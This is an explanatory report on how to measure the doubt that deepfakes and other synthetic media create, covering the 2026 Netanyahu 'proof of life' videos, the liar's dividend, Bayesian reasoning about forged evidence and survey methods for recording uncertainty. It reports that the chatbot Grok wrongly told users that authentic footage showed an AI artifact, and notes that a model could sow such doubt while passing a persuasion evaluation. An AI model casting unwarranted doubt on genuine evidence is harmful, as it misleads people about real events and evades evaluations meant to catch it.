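# Measuring the doubt that synthetic media causes, and not only the false beliefs

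## How synthetic media can do harm without being believed

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that someone has made or substantially altered with AI. The best-known kind is the deepfake, which is synthetic audio or video of a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Fakes can do harm by deceiving people, but they can also leave people unsure what to believe. People may also hear so much about fakes that they stop trusting authentic recordings, which show what happened and have not been deceptively altered. Both kinds of doubt are harder to measure than deception because the people affected may not hold any false beliefs.

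### The doubted videos of March 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In the war's second week a rumour spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traced the rumour for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Fabrications contributed to it, including an apparently AI-generated video of a man resembling Netanyahu lying on a mound of rubble. On 12 March Netanyahu gave his first press conference of the war, by video link. Social media users shared a screenshot in which one of his hands seemed to have six fingers, and claimed that the man on screen was an AI double.

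The footage was real. Chopra (2026) reported for the news agency AFP, in *What's real anymore?*, that the apparent sixth finger was an oddly lit part of the palm. AI video generators had also largely stopped producing extra fingers by then, so even a real sixth finger would have been poor evidence of a fake. Both points received little attention amid the uproar. One post on X asking whether Netanyahu was "no more" drew nearly five million views, and Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the hand showed "a classic AI artifact", according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

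On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café on the outskirts of Jerusalem, in which he joked over a coffee about the rumour that he was dead and held up both hands for the camera. Reuters checked the video against evidence from outside the clip (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026, *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*). It matched the interior to file imagery of the café and confirmed the date from other photos and videos of the visit that the café had posted that day.

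Doubters of Netanyahu's video objected that the cup stayed full after a large sip and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024, though two computer scientists at Northwestern University examined the screen and read 2026. Tuquero reports that GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no sign of AI in the video or its sound, while the Northwestern researchers got mixed results from detection software. Another tool rated the clip "96.9 percent AI-generated", and conspiracy theorists shared that figure as proof. Netanyahu posted two more videos over the next two days, the second with the US ambassador, and people doubted those as well.

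The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count doesn't measure how much harm was done. It includes people who repeated the rumour to debunk it, and view counts include people who laughed and scrolled on. Neither figure separates people who concluded that Netanyahu was dead from those who merely stopped being sure he was alive. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that logs incidents involving AI. Its machine-written entry, *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026), which does not represent the organisation's official views, listed the authentic videos as suspected deepfakes that might mislead viewers, with no direct harm confirmed. The entry got the problem backwards, because the videos were real and many people no longer believed them.

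A *false belief* means accepting a false claim as true, or a true claim as false. *Induced uncertainty* occurs when some exposure moves a person from holding a view on a claim to not knowing whether it is true. Someone who decided that Netanyahu had died, or that the café video was fabricated, held a false belief. Someone who watched the press conference without questioning it, then saw the screenshot and could no longer say whether the footage was real, had become uncertain. In ordinary speech, "doubt" covers both people, which is one reason claims about doubt are so hard to interpret precisely.

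### Three routes to doubt

Synthetic media can produce doubt in three ways: a viewer is unsure whether a fake is real, a viewer comes to doubt authentic material, or someone exploits that doubt to deny real evidence. Each requires a different measurement.

Uncertainty about a fake is the easiest kind to study, because researchers can show people a fake and ask them about it. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, scholars of political communication, describe such a study in Good Authority. It was a survey experiment, in which different respondents see different material and then answer the same questions. The 2,005 respondents resembled the British voting-age population in age, gender and education. The material came from a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which an AI-generated Barack Obama insults Donald Trump, until the screen splits and reveals the actor Jordan Peele doing the voice. One group saw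 a four-second clip with the insult, another saw the first 26 seconds, which also left out the reveal, and the third saw the whole video.

Each person saw a version chosen at random, a method called *random assignment*. If people had picked their own clip, those who chose the insult might already have differed from the rest in politics or trust. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything, including traits nobody thought to measure. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the clips caused the difference. The version shown to the other group, called the *comparison condition*, was the full video.

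Viewers of the deceptive cuts were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it than viewers of the full video, which explained that it was a deepfake. But on average 36 percent of those who saw a deceptive cut could not tell whether it was true, against 27.5 percent of those who saw the full video. A study that measured only belief would have missed this difference. Because both groups watched a deepfake, the gap of 8.5 percentage points measures the effect of leaving out the explanation, not the effect of seeing a deepfake rather than none. Vaccari and Chadwick also found that respondents who were unsure about a deceptive cut trusted news on social media less. This is weaker evidence of cause, because the researchers could randomly assign the clips but not the uncertainty. They controlled for how trusting each person had been beforehand, but unsure people may have differed from the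 others in other ways.

Netanyahu faced doubt about authentic material. Such doubt does not require a fake of the event, only the knowledge that someone could have made one. Fakes of real events can add to it. After a deadly strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, an official Iranian account posted a photograph of a child's bloodied backpack, which AFP found was very likely AI-generated. The strike was real, but a reader who learns that the photograph is fake may trust the next picture from Minab a little less, even if it is genuine. Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, told Chopra that distrust of real news is now a bigger problem than belief in disinformation. This is an expert's judgement, and the Netanyahu episode cannot confirm it, because a collection of posts does not measure a population's level of trust.

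Some of the distrust is also reasonable. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, from October 2026, the forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) says the research group had found an Israeli-backed campaign using AI-generated videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government, so it was reasonable for an Iranian to be wary of a clip from Jerusalem. Researchers have to determine how much doubt the real risk of forgery justifies before they can call the rest harm.

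The remaining route depends on a person with something to hide. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named it the *liar's dividend* in *Deep Fakes* (2019), a long survey of the harms that the technology might do, which they had posted in draft in July 2018. They used "deep fake" more loosely than the definition above, for any hyper-realistic digital falsification of images, video or audio. Most of the harms they list, from sabotaged elections to public panic, arise when people believe in something that did not happen. They call the liar's dividend "different in kind" because the liar denies something that did happen.

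Chesney and Citron describe two ways a liar can deny the truth. The first is to forge evidence that contradicts the accusation, which is risky because someone may expose the forgery. The second is to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, which requires no forgery. For example, an official recorded doing something disgraceful can call the recording a deepfake, and people may believe the denial because they know convincing fakes exist and cannot tell them from authentic recordings. Chesney and Citron note that this liar's dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes. If they are right, a media-literacy campaign could reduce belief in fakes and also help liars, and measuring only the first effect would make the campaign look like a clear success.

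This was a prediction made without data, based on how people reason and on the history of the phrase "fake news". Experiments came later, notably in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which found that such denials win politicians support against written reports but mostly fail against video. The Netanyahu affair doesn't fit the argument, because the man in the footage wanted people to believe it, and nobody was calling it AI to escape blame for what it showed.

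### Doubt as an older strategy

People deliberately produced doubt long before they had AI. A 1969 document from the US cigarette company Brown & Williamson, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, includes the line "Doubt is our product". Its writer thought doubt was the best way to compete with the facts about smoking and disease already in the public's mind. Three years later Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's lobbying body, described its strategy over the previous twenty years in a memo excerpted in Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*. The first element was "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Panzer called this a holding strategy, never meant to win. The industry needed to keep the question open in court, politics and public opinion, which it could do without convincing smokers that cigarettes were safe. *The science of spin*,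 an article on similar campaigns by makers of asbestos, opioids and the insecticide DDT, also describes how companies benefit when a confused audience delays action that would hurt them.

Pomerantsev and Weiss made a similar argument about Russian state media in *The Menace of Unreality* (2014). In their view, the Kremlin's disinformation works "not to persuade" but "to sow confusion", by spreading conspiracy theories and falsehoods that need not agree with one another. This kind of evidence is useful for establishing intentions but much less useful for measuring results. Panzer's memo proves what the industry was trying to do, but it can't be used to estimate how many smokers who would otherwise have quit were left unsure. Pomerantsev and Weiss describe confusion as the effect of the Kremlin's output, but they base this on their reading of its methods, not on a survey of its audience.

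AI makes misleading material cheaper to produce and more realistic, but it has not replaced material made without AI. By 1 April 2026, AFP had published more than 500 debunks of false information about the Iran war, and between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI.

### What a count of false beliefs misses

Suppose 100 people hear the true claim that a recording of a mayor accepting a bribe is authentic. At first, 80 accept the claim, 10 reject it and 10 are unsure. The mayor's allies then run a campaign suggesting that the recording could be a deepfake.

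| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the true claim | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Reject it (false belief) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Unsure | 10 | 40 | +30 |

A score that counts only false beliefs shows no change, because 10 residents think the recording is fake both before and after the campaign. But suppose that removing the mayor takes a petition with 60 signatures, and that only people who accept the recording will sign. The petition succeeds easily before the campaign and fails afterwards.

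Dropping the unsure answers and scoring only the rest does little better. Of the people with an opinion, 80 out of 90 (89 percent) were right at the start and 50 out of 60 (83 percent) at the end. The score falls by only six percentage points, even though 30 fewer people were right.

The totals don't show how individual people changed their answers. They would be the same whether 30 people went from accepting the claim to being unsure, or 20 people did that, 10 others went from accepting to rejecting, and 10 who had rejected the claim became unsure. In the second case the campaign did create false beliefs, but the total rejecting the claim stayed the same because an equal number of people stopped rejecting it. Only a record of each person's answer before and after the campaign can distinguish the two cases. The change in the totals is also harmful only if the claim is true. If the recording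 had been forged, the same table would show 30 fewer people believing a falsehood, and the campaign would have helped the town.

A change over time also doesn't prove that the campaign caused it. A good interview by the mayor that week, for example, could have contributed. A comparison condition helps separate the campaign's effect from other causes. If a second hundred residents, chosen at random, had not seen the campaign, and acceptance among them had fallen from 80 to 75 over the same days, the campaign would account for about 25 of the 30 lost believers, and the other five would have stopped believing anyway.

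Results like these come in percentage points. Where researchers ask for a rating instead, such as trust in the news from 0 to 100, they often report the effect in *standard deviations*. The standard deviation describes how widely people's answers spread around the average. To get the effect, researchers subtract the comparison group's average from the exposed group's average and divide by that spread:

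effect = (average of exposed group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

If trust averages 50 in the comparison group and 46 in the exposed group, and the standard deviation is 20, the effect is −4 ÷ 20, or −0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the typical exposed person is about as trusting as someone at the 42nd percentile of the comparison group, instead of the 50th. Using standard deviations lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but it doesn't show whether an effect matters. A fall of 0.2 might be trivial if it affected one viewer for an afternoon, but serious if it lasted and reached a whole electorate.

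The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, often before release to judge its risks. An evaluation of persuasion might have the model write messages about a claim, show them to randomly assigned readers, and count how many end up with a false belief. A model that had the same effect on its readers as the mayor's allies had on the town would score zero on that test. A model can have this effect without producing a deepfake, as when Grok cast doubt on a real press conference with a few sentences of text.

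## Deciding when doubt counts as harm

In the example of the mayor, 30 residents stopped believing an authentic recording and the town lost its petition. The town was worse off, but the 30 residents may still have reasoned well. If forged recordings of politicians had been common there, a careful resident would have hesitated too. *Warranted doubt* is the loss of confidence that the actual risk of forgery justifies, and any doubt beyond that is *unwarranted*. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to estimate what a careful person would believe after seeing the same recording.

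### How forgery weakens evidence

*The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) argues that deepfakes threaten knowledge because they reduce the information that videos carry. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical literature, explains the argument's definition of information, which comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal carries the information that something is true if the signal is more likely to appear when that thing is true than when it is false. The bigger the difference, the more information it carries. Fallis compares videos to the coral snake's red, yellow and black stripes, which indicate that it is venomous. Some harmless king snakes look much the same, and as they multiply, the stripes become a poorer guide to which snakes are dangerous. An authentic video likewise becomes weaker evidence when convincing fakes are common, even though nobody has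 altered it.

A rule of probability called *Bayes' theorem* shows how much weaker. Suppose a viewer thinks it equally likely that a politician did or didn't take a bribe. Her *prior*, meaning her belief before she sees the evidence, is 0.5. If he took the bribe, there is a 0.6 chance that a video of it appears. If he didn't, there is a 0.01 chance that a fake appears. After seeing the video, her belief that he took the bribe should be:

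(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.98

The top line is the chance that he took the bribe and a video appeared. The bottom line adds the chance that he didn't and a fake appeared, so it covers every way she could have come to see such a video. If the chance of a fake rises to 0.2, the video justifies much less confidence:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

A viewer whose belief falls from 0.98 to 0.75 has responded correctly to a greater risk of fakes. If her belief falls to 0.5, she is treating the video as worthless, which would be right only if the chance of a fake were also 0.6. Of that 0.48 fall, 0.23 is warranted and 0.25 is not. By the same standard, a viewer who stays at 0.98 when fakes are common trusts the video too much.

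The warranted part is still a loss, and better reasoning can't recover it. If half of 1,000 accusations like this one are true, a viewer who reasons perfectly accepts those with a video and rejects the others. When fakes are rare, she gets 795 right: 300 true accusations with a video and 495 false ones without. When the chance of a fake is 0.2, she gets 700 right, because fakes now accompany 100 of the false accusations instead of five. An evaluator should report this loss of evidence separately from errors of reasoning, because training might reduce the errors, but restoring the evidence takes fewer fakes or better ways to authenticate recordings.

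How much doubt is warranted also depends on what the viewer believed beforehand:

| Belief before the video | Belief after, if the chance of a fake is 0.01 | Belief after, if it is 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.96 |

When fakes become common, a viewer who already thought the bribe was likely barely needs to change her mind, while one who thought it unlikely should still think so after seeing the video. If the recording is authentic, the second viewer will be wrong even though she didn't reason badly.

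*Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an account by Washington University in St. Louis of research done there, describes how Americans judged real footage of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president. Half of the Republicans believed it was authentic, but only 20 percent of the Democrats did. With a real clip of Donald Trump urging caution about COVID-19, 81 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats recognized it as real. The risk of forgery can't explain these gaps, since both parties judged the same clips. Lucas, one of the researchers, blames motivated reasoning, in which people accept what suits their side. But people who reason carefully but start with different beliefs could also disagree this much. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people how likely they thought the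 event was before showing them the clip.

### Which fakes count

The chances of 0.01 and 0.2 are invented. Anyone estimating the actual chance must first decide which fakes to count. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) argues that fakes weaken authentic material as evidence only if they are convincing and relevant. Most deepfakes, for example, are pornographic and give people little reason to doubt a video of a politician's speech.

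Harris concludes that the threat depends on how prone an environment is to contain fakes, so counting the convincing, relevant fakes in circulation isn't enough either. Harris imagines an authentic video of a politician using a slur, released just as his opponents are about to fabricate one. No fake exists, but viewers could easily have been fooled. The mere ability to make fakes also can't be what matters, because people have always been able to lie and we still learn from what they tell us. Harris's conclusion fits the intuition that a video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of him uttering a platitude, which few people would bother to forge. There is no single forgery rate for video, so evaluators need a rate for the particular kind of claim. Where nobody has measured that rate, they should test whether their own conclusion holds across a range of plausible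 rates.

Fallis points out that a person can watch a genuine video, form a true belief and still lack knowledge, because watching videos has become an unreliable way to form beliefs. A survey would not show this damage, because the person would answer correctly.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) worries more about deepfakes' effect on speakers than on viewers. Most of what people know about public events comes from *testimony*, or what others tell them. They can rely on it partly because a speaker who keeps saying false things gets a reputation as a liar or a fool. Rini argues that recordings support this system as an *epistemic backstop*, a check people can use when they doubt someone's word.

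Recordings sometimes expose a lie. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape emerged on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. Rini thinks recordings matter even more as a deterrent. Someone who knows that a phone may have been recording has a reason to tell the truth, even if no recording ever emerges. She fears a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which people learn that anyone can plausibly challenge even a damning recording. These disputes would weaken the deterrent even if nobody believed a fake.

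A hypothetical calculation, not taken from Rini, shows how the deterrent could fail. Suppose a lie would gain an official 10 points of popularity, exposure would lose him 60, and there is a one in four chance that a recording contradicts him. If everyone would accept the recording, his average loss from exposure is 15 points, which is more than he gains by lying. If calling the recording a deepfake would halve the damage, his average loss falls to 7.5 points and lying benefits him, whether or not the public's doubt is warranted.

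Photoshop didn't destroy trust in testimony, although people have known for decades that photographs can be doctored. Rini argues that faked video is a greater threat, because people who doubt a photograph have been able to ask for footage. She also thinks that video feels more like reality than a still image does, and that machine learning lets people fake it quickly and in bulk. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and said that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Journalists then found two recordings from different angles, which were persuasive because people assumed that nobody could fake such footage overnight. If that assumption fails, a second recording is much weaker evidence.

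Rini supports her argument with cases, not measurements, and she only suspects that people lie less than they did before recordings became common. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, politicians' false claims of fakery mostly failed against video, which suggests that the backstop was still working at the time. But the experiments tested audiences, and Rini's main claim is about speakers. Testing her claim would mean measuring whether people make more false statements when they expect others to dismiss any recording.

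### Trust in practices, not only in pictures

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) disputes Rini's account of why recordings had authority. Rini holds that watching a video is currently much like seeing the event for oneself, and that deepfakes would reduce it to taking someone's word. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers were always relying on other people. Even trusting a thermometer means relying on people to have designed, made and maintained it properly. Recordings similarly depend on photographers, editors and publishers who follow shared norms and punish those who break them. On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect system less reliable, but they don't turn recordings into a different kind of evidence.

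Habgood-Coote's history of photography supports this. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune that he had made by putting communards' heads on actors' bodies. American newspapers routinely altered photographs in the late nineteenth century, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody" faked. Drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, he argues that trust grew as press photographers publicly committed to accuracy and turned "faker" into an insult.

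One part of his case is out of date. He took the crude fakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin that appeared in 2022 as evidence that convincing deepfakes are hard to make. By 2026, convincing still images at least were easy to make. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) produced 1,200 images from automatically written prompts, with no selection by hand. People did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators.

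The main argument doesn't depend on how hard fakes are to make, but it applies only to recordings from people who follow norms against faking. A newspaper that fires photographers for faking pictures gives readers a reason to trust it that an anonymous account on X doesn't. If the chance of a fake were 0.01 for the newspaper and 0.2 for the account, the same video would justify a belief of 0.98 if it came from the newspaper and 0.75 if it came from the account. If news about deepfakes lowers people's confidence in the newspaper as much as in the account, at least some of that doubt is probably unwarranted.

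Rini responds to those who welcome a shift away from recordings by arguing that, even if people relied on them too much, the transition would be disruptive because nobody alive has experience of managing without them. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, also looks for a replacement in better institutions rather than digital tools.

### How well people can spot fakes

If people could recognise fakes by looking or listening, the fakes would justify little doubt. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested whether people could tell AI-generated text, images and voices from human ones. Accuracy clustered around chance. Only eight of the 34 estimates were clearly above 50 percent: all three for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text. Several studies had fewer than ten judges, so some of the other estimates may have fallen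 short only because there was too little data. The review did not include video, but *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, cites earlier research in which people did no better than chance on deepfake videos and overestimated their ability.

Tan and colleagues measured errors in both directions. They showed each of their 136 participants, none recruited for forensic training, ten authentic and ten synthetic photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Participants could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", and 5.4 percent of answers were "unsure". Excluding those, participants judged 64.8 percent of the photographs correctly. They accepted 34.6 percent of the synthetic photographs as real and rejected 35.8 percent of the authentic ones as synthetic. They rejected just over half of the authentic receipts.

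At these error rates, a picture looking real is weak evidence that it is authentic. If half of all pictures were synthetic, that impression should raise a viewer's confidence that a picture is authentic from 50 percent to only 65 percent. If the synthetic half all came from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the hardest of the six generators to detect, confidence should rise to only about 55 percent. Asking a chatbot wouldn't have solved the problem. Four AI models classified every authentic photograph correctly, but on average they detected only 5.9 percent of the fakes from that generator.

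The impression that a picture looks fake can be even more misleading. Suppose 50 pictures in 1,000 are synthetic. At the same error rates, people would reject about 33 of those and 340 of the 950 authentic ones, so more than nine in ten of the rejected pictures would be authentic. If half of the pictures were synthetic, as Hany Farid estimates for widely viewed online content, only about 35 percent of the rejected pictures would be authentic. Whether judging by eye causes mostly unwarranted doubt therefore depends on what share of the pictures is synthetic.

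These error rates may not carry over to everyday life. The researchers told participants that some images might be AI-generated, which could have made them more suspicious than usual. The images also came without an account name or news report. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that technical quality is not necessarily what makes visual misinformation believable, so tests of isolated pictures leave out much of what people use to judge them.

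Some of the cues that people use are poor. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed 333 Americans a two-minute recorded lecture on viruses. One randomly chosen group saw a version with a faint moving copy of the picture laid over the original, and found the lecture less credible. Part of this doubt may have been justified, because the researchers had altered the video. But the overlay was no evidence that the facts about viruses were wrong, and the credibility rating combined how accurate, authentic and believable the message seemed.

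### Scepticism and cynicism

Two people may distrust the same video equally but respond differently to what they learn next. A sceptic wants better evidence and changes her mind when she gets it, while a cynic does not respond to evidence. Suppose that the chance of a fake is 0.2 and that three independent recordings of the politician's bribe appear. A careful sceptic's belief that the bribe happened rises with each recording, from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.9, then 0.96, while the cynic's stays at 0.5.

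This works only if the recordings are independent. If one forger could have made all three, the second and third add little evidence, and a sceptic would be right to want another kind, such as Reuters' checks on Netanyahu's café video.

Cavedon-Taylor reports a similar idea from the philosopher Taylor Matthews, who argues that deepfakes encourage "intellectual cynicism", a habit of distrusting practices such as treating recordings as evidence, and withdrawing from them. Rini describes people who come across so much rubbish that they give up assessing information and believe whatever fits their worldview. Such people may believe some things too easily while distrusting everything else. For instance, the conspiracy theorists who rejected each new Netanyahu video readily believed a detection tool that labelled one fake.

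A single question about trust can't distinguish a sceptic from a cynic, because both may give a low answer. An evaluator could instead show people weak evidence and then strong evidence that a clip is authentic, and record how much each changes their belief. A sceptic's belief should change more after the strong evidence. It also helps to test people on both true and false claims, since a cynic doubts both alike. Such uniform doubt reflects response bias, a general readiness to call things false, rather than discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

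### Three hard cases

Doubt about a fake helps a viewer who would otherwise have believed it, but harms one who already knew the claim was false and is now unsure. In Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment, the deceptive cuts of the fake Obama video left more people unsure than the full video with its explanation did, but did not lead more people to believe it. The additional unsure viewers must therefore have come mainly from people who would have rejected the insult as fake after seeing the full video, so their uncertainty was a harm. It wasn't necessarily a reasoning error, though. Where fakes are common, a viewer who gives a claim a 0.1 probability of being true should raise that to 0.25 after seeing a convincing clip, even if the clip is fake.

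When a viewer is unsure about an authentic clip, the evaluator has to consider what else she knew. If she saw the café video only on Netanyahu's account, she had some reason to hesitate, but much less if she had also read Reuters' checks. Her answer alone doesn't show whether her doubt was warranted, because one person might tick "unsure" at 0.75 confidence and another at 0.5. Even if her doubt is fully warranted, the evaluator should still count the lost true belief as a harm, caused by forgery rather than by a failing in the viewer.

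Someone who had no view before watching a clip can't suffer induced uncertainty as defined here, because she has no view to lose. She is unsure before and after the clip, so her recorded answers don't change. But if the clip is authentic, she may have missed the chance to learn something true, which Fallis counts as part of the threat. A comparison condition can reveal this. Suppose 60 of 100 people with no view accept an authentic clip when they simply watch it, but only 40 of a similar 100 accept it when told it could be a deepfake. About 20 people in the second group have missed out on a true belief, although nobody has gone from believing to doubting.

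## Recording uncertainty about a single claim

Before an evaluator can say how much of a person's doubt is warranted, she needs a record of how much that person doubts. Researchers usually ask in one of four ways. For the recording of the mayor taking a bribe, the questions might read:

| Method | Question | Answer read as uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Don't know" option | Is the recording authentic: yes, no or don't know? | "Don't know" |
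| Midpoint of an agreement scale | Do you agree that the recording is authentic? | "Neither agree nor disagree" |
| Confidence rating | Is it authentic, yes or no? How sure are you? | "Not at all sure" |
| Stated probability | How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that the recording is authentic? | A figure near 50 percent |

People also give answers such as "don't know" when they are in a hurry, don't care or would rather not say, so counting these answers doesn't show exactly how many people are uncertain. The experiment that started research on deepfakes and uncertainty relied on the "don't know" option.

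### The Obama experiment

Vaccari and Chadwick published their experiment with the fake Obama video in 2020. After watching one of the three cuts, each respondent answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to the question "Did Barack Obama ever call Donald Trump a 'dipshit'?" Vaccari and Chadwick counted "I don't know" as uncertainty, although researchers often discard such answers as missing data. They reasoned that people find it less embarrassing to tick "I don't know" than to answer a direct question about how uncertain they are.

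| Version | Viewers | Yes | No | I don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-second clip | 653 | 14.9% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 683 | 16.4% | 46.7% | 36.9% |
| Full video, which reveals the fake | 669 | 16.9% | 55.6% | 27.5% |

The differences in "yes" answers are small enough to be chance, but the difference in "don't know" answers is too large for that. The gap in "don't know" answers between the deceptive cuts and the full video was 8.5 percentage points, and with groups of this size, the true gap is plausibly between about 4 and 13 points.

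Oddly, 16.9 percent of the people who had just seen the fake revealed still answered "yes". Some may not have paid attention. Others may have assumed that Obama had used the word in private, since the question asked whether he *ever* had. Vaccari and Chadwick included "ever" so that people would report what they believed and not merely recall the clip. They concede that it may have inflated the "don't know" answers, because nobody in the survey could know what Obama says in private. They argue that random assignment spread people who read the question this literally evenly across the groups, so the comparison between groups still holds. That is a good defence of the 8.5-point gap, but not of the percentages within each group, so the study can't support a claim that a third of viewers are unsure after watching a deepfake.

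The study had no group that saw no deepfake, so the data also fit two explanations. If 36 percent of people who had watched nothing would have answered "I don't know", the deceptive cuts created no uncertainty and the full video removed some. If only 20 percent would have given that answer, all three versions created uncertainty.

### From uncertainty to distrust

To link uncertainty about the video to lower trust in news on social media, Vaccari and Chadwick used *mediation analysis*, which breaks an effect into steps. In the first step, seeing a deceptive cut instead of the full video raised the chance of a "don't know" answer by 0.085. In the second, people who gave that answer scored 0.175 lower on trust than other people who had been equally trusting beforehand. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

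0.085 × (−0.175) = −0.015

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.026 to −0.007, so it excludes zero, but the effect is tiny. Respondents chose among four levels of trust, from "not at all" to "a great deal". If neighbouring levels are one point apart, as the reported figures suggest, an effect of −0.015 is equivalent to one viewer in 67 moving down one level.

The weakness is in the second step, where random assignment no longer helps. A wary person might both tick "I don't know" and distrust social media. If enough people were like that, the product would be negative even if doubt about the video had changed nobody's trust. Similarly, Tufts University's *Silent Identities* suggests that some people who say they are "not sure" whether they own a gun may know, but be too sceptical of political institutions to tell a pollster.

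Before watching the video, the people who later said "I don't know" were no less trusting than the rest. However, Vaccari and Chadwick's model explained less than 8 percent of the variation in later trust, even with earlier trust included, so much of that variation could come from other differences between the unsure and the sure.

Random assignment does allow a direct comparison of trust between the three groups. Average trust was 0.67 after the four-second clip and 0.71 after each of the other two versions, a difference well within chance. These averages provide no evidence for an indirect effect of −0.015, but one could still exist, since the study was too small to detect a change of that size.

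Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found the same pattern with authentic footage. Their 182 participants, recruited through German-language social media, watched a real clip of an American politician slurring a speech. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. Trust in the media did not differ detectably between the two groups. But the more strongly participants thought the clip was manipulated, the less they trusted the media. The correlation was −0.20, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Doubting the clip may have lowered their trust, but people who already distrusted the media may also have been more likely to doubt the clip.

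Vaccari and Chadwick's finding that the fake did not deceive more people applies to 2018 technology. A human impersonator supplied the voice, and the insult was out of character for a politician known for his composure. Later studies have found stronger effects on what viewers believe or feel. Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), an experiment with 2,085 people, found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while fakes in text alone did not. Both conventionally edited and AI-generated videos did this, so better technology can't be the whole reason for the contrast with Vaccari and Chadwick's 2020 result. Dan's fakes also alleged scandals rather than showing a politician say one rude word, and the damage appeared in attitudes, emotions and voting intentions rather than in answers to a factual question.

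NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) describes a study of 8,070 people in several countries. Those who had already seen a viral deepfake of Kim Kardashian were more likely to believe its claim that she manipulates people for money. But the researchers did not assign anyone to see it, and people who spend time where such videos circulate may be more likely to believe them anyway.

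### Other reasons for saying "don't know"

Vaccari and Chadwick distinguish uncertainty from *ambivalence*. Uncertain people lack information, and more of it could settle the matter, while ambivalent people have conflicting opinions, which more information may only bring into sharper conflict. The researchers treated "I don't know" as uncertainty when they asked what Obama had said. When they asked how much people trusted social media, they treated the same answer as ambivalence and excluded the 6.5 percent who gave it. This interpretation is reasonable, but the respondents did not say which they meant.

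People can also answer "don't know" out of haste. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys and found that people chose "no opinion" more often late in a survey and when they put little effort into answering. The questions were about attitudes, but a tired respondent can skip a question of fact just as easily. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the Obama result, because the group that saw the longest video gave the fewest "don't know" answers.

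People also differ in how sure they want to be before they answer. Pew Research Center (2010) considered adding "or don't you know" to a question about the unemployment rate, but worried that people who were fairly sure of the right figure would say they didn't know. The Argument's *What women "don't know"* suggests that women say "I don't know" to pollsters more often than men partly because they hold themselves to a higher standard. If so, comparing "don't know" rates between men and women would partly measure caution rather than knowledge.

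Leaving out a "don't know" option creates the opposite problem, because people who don't know will guess. In *A Measurement Gap?*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) assigned 1,253 Americans to different versions of nine questions on disputed facts, such as where Obama was born. In the version modelled on commercial polls, respondents were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. In a version that offered "don't know", discouraged guessing and dropped a line about what "some people believe", the gap was 21 points. Dropping that line alone did not reduce the gap. Much of the apparent disagreement about facts seems to have come from people who had no firm belief and guessed in their party's favour. Because the researchers introduced the "don't know" option and the discouragement together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

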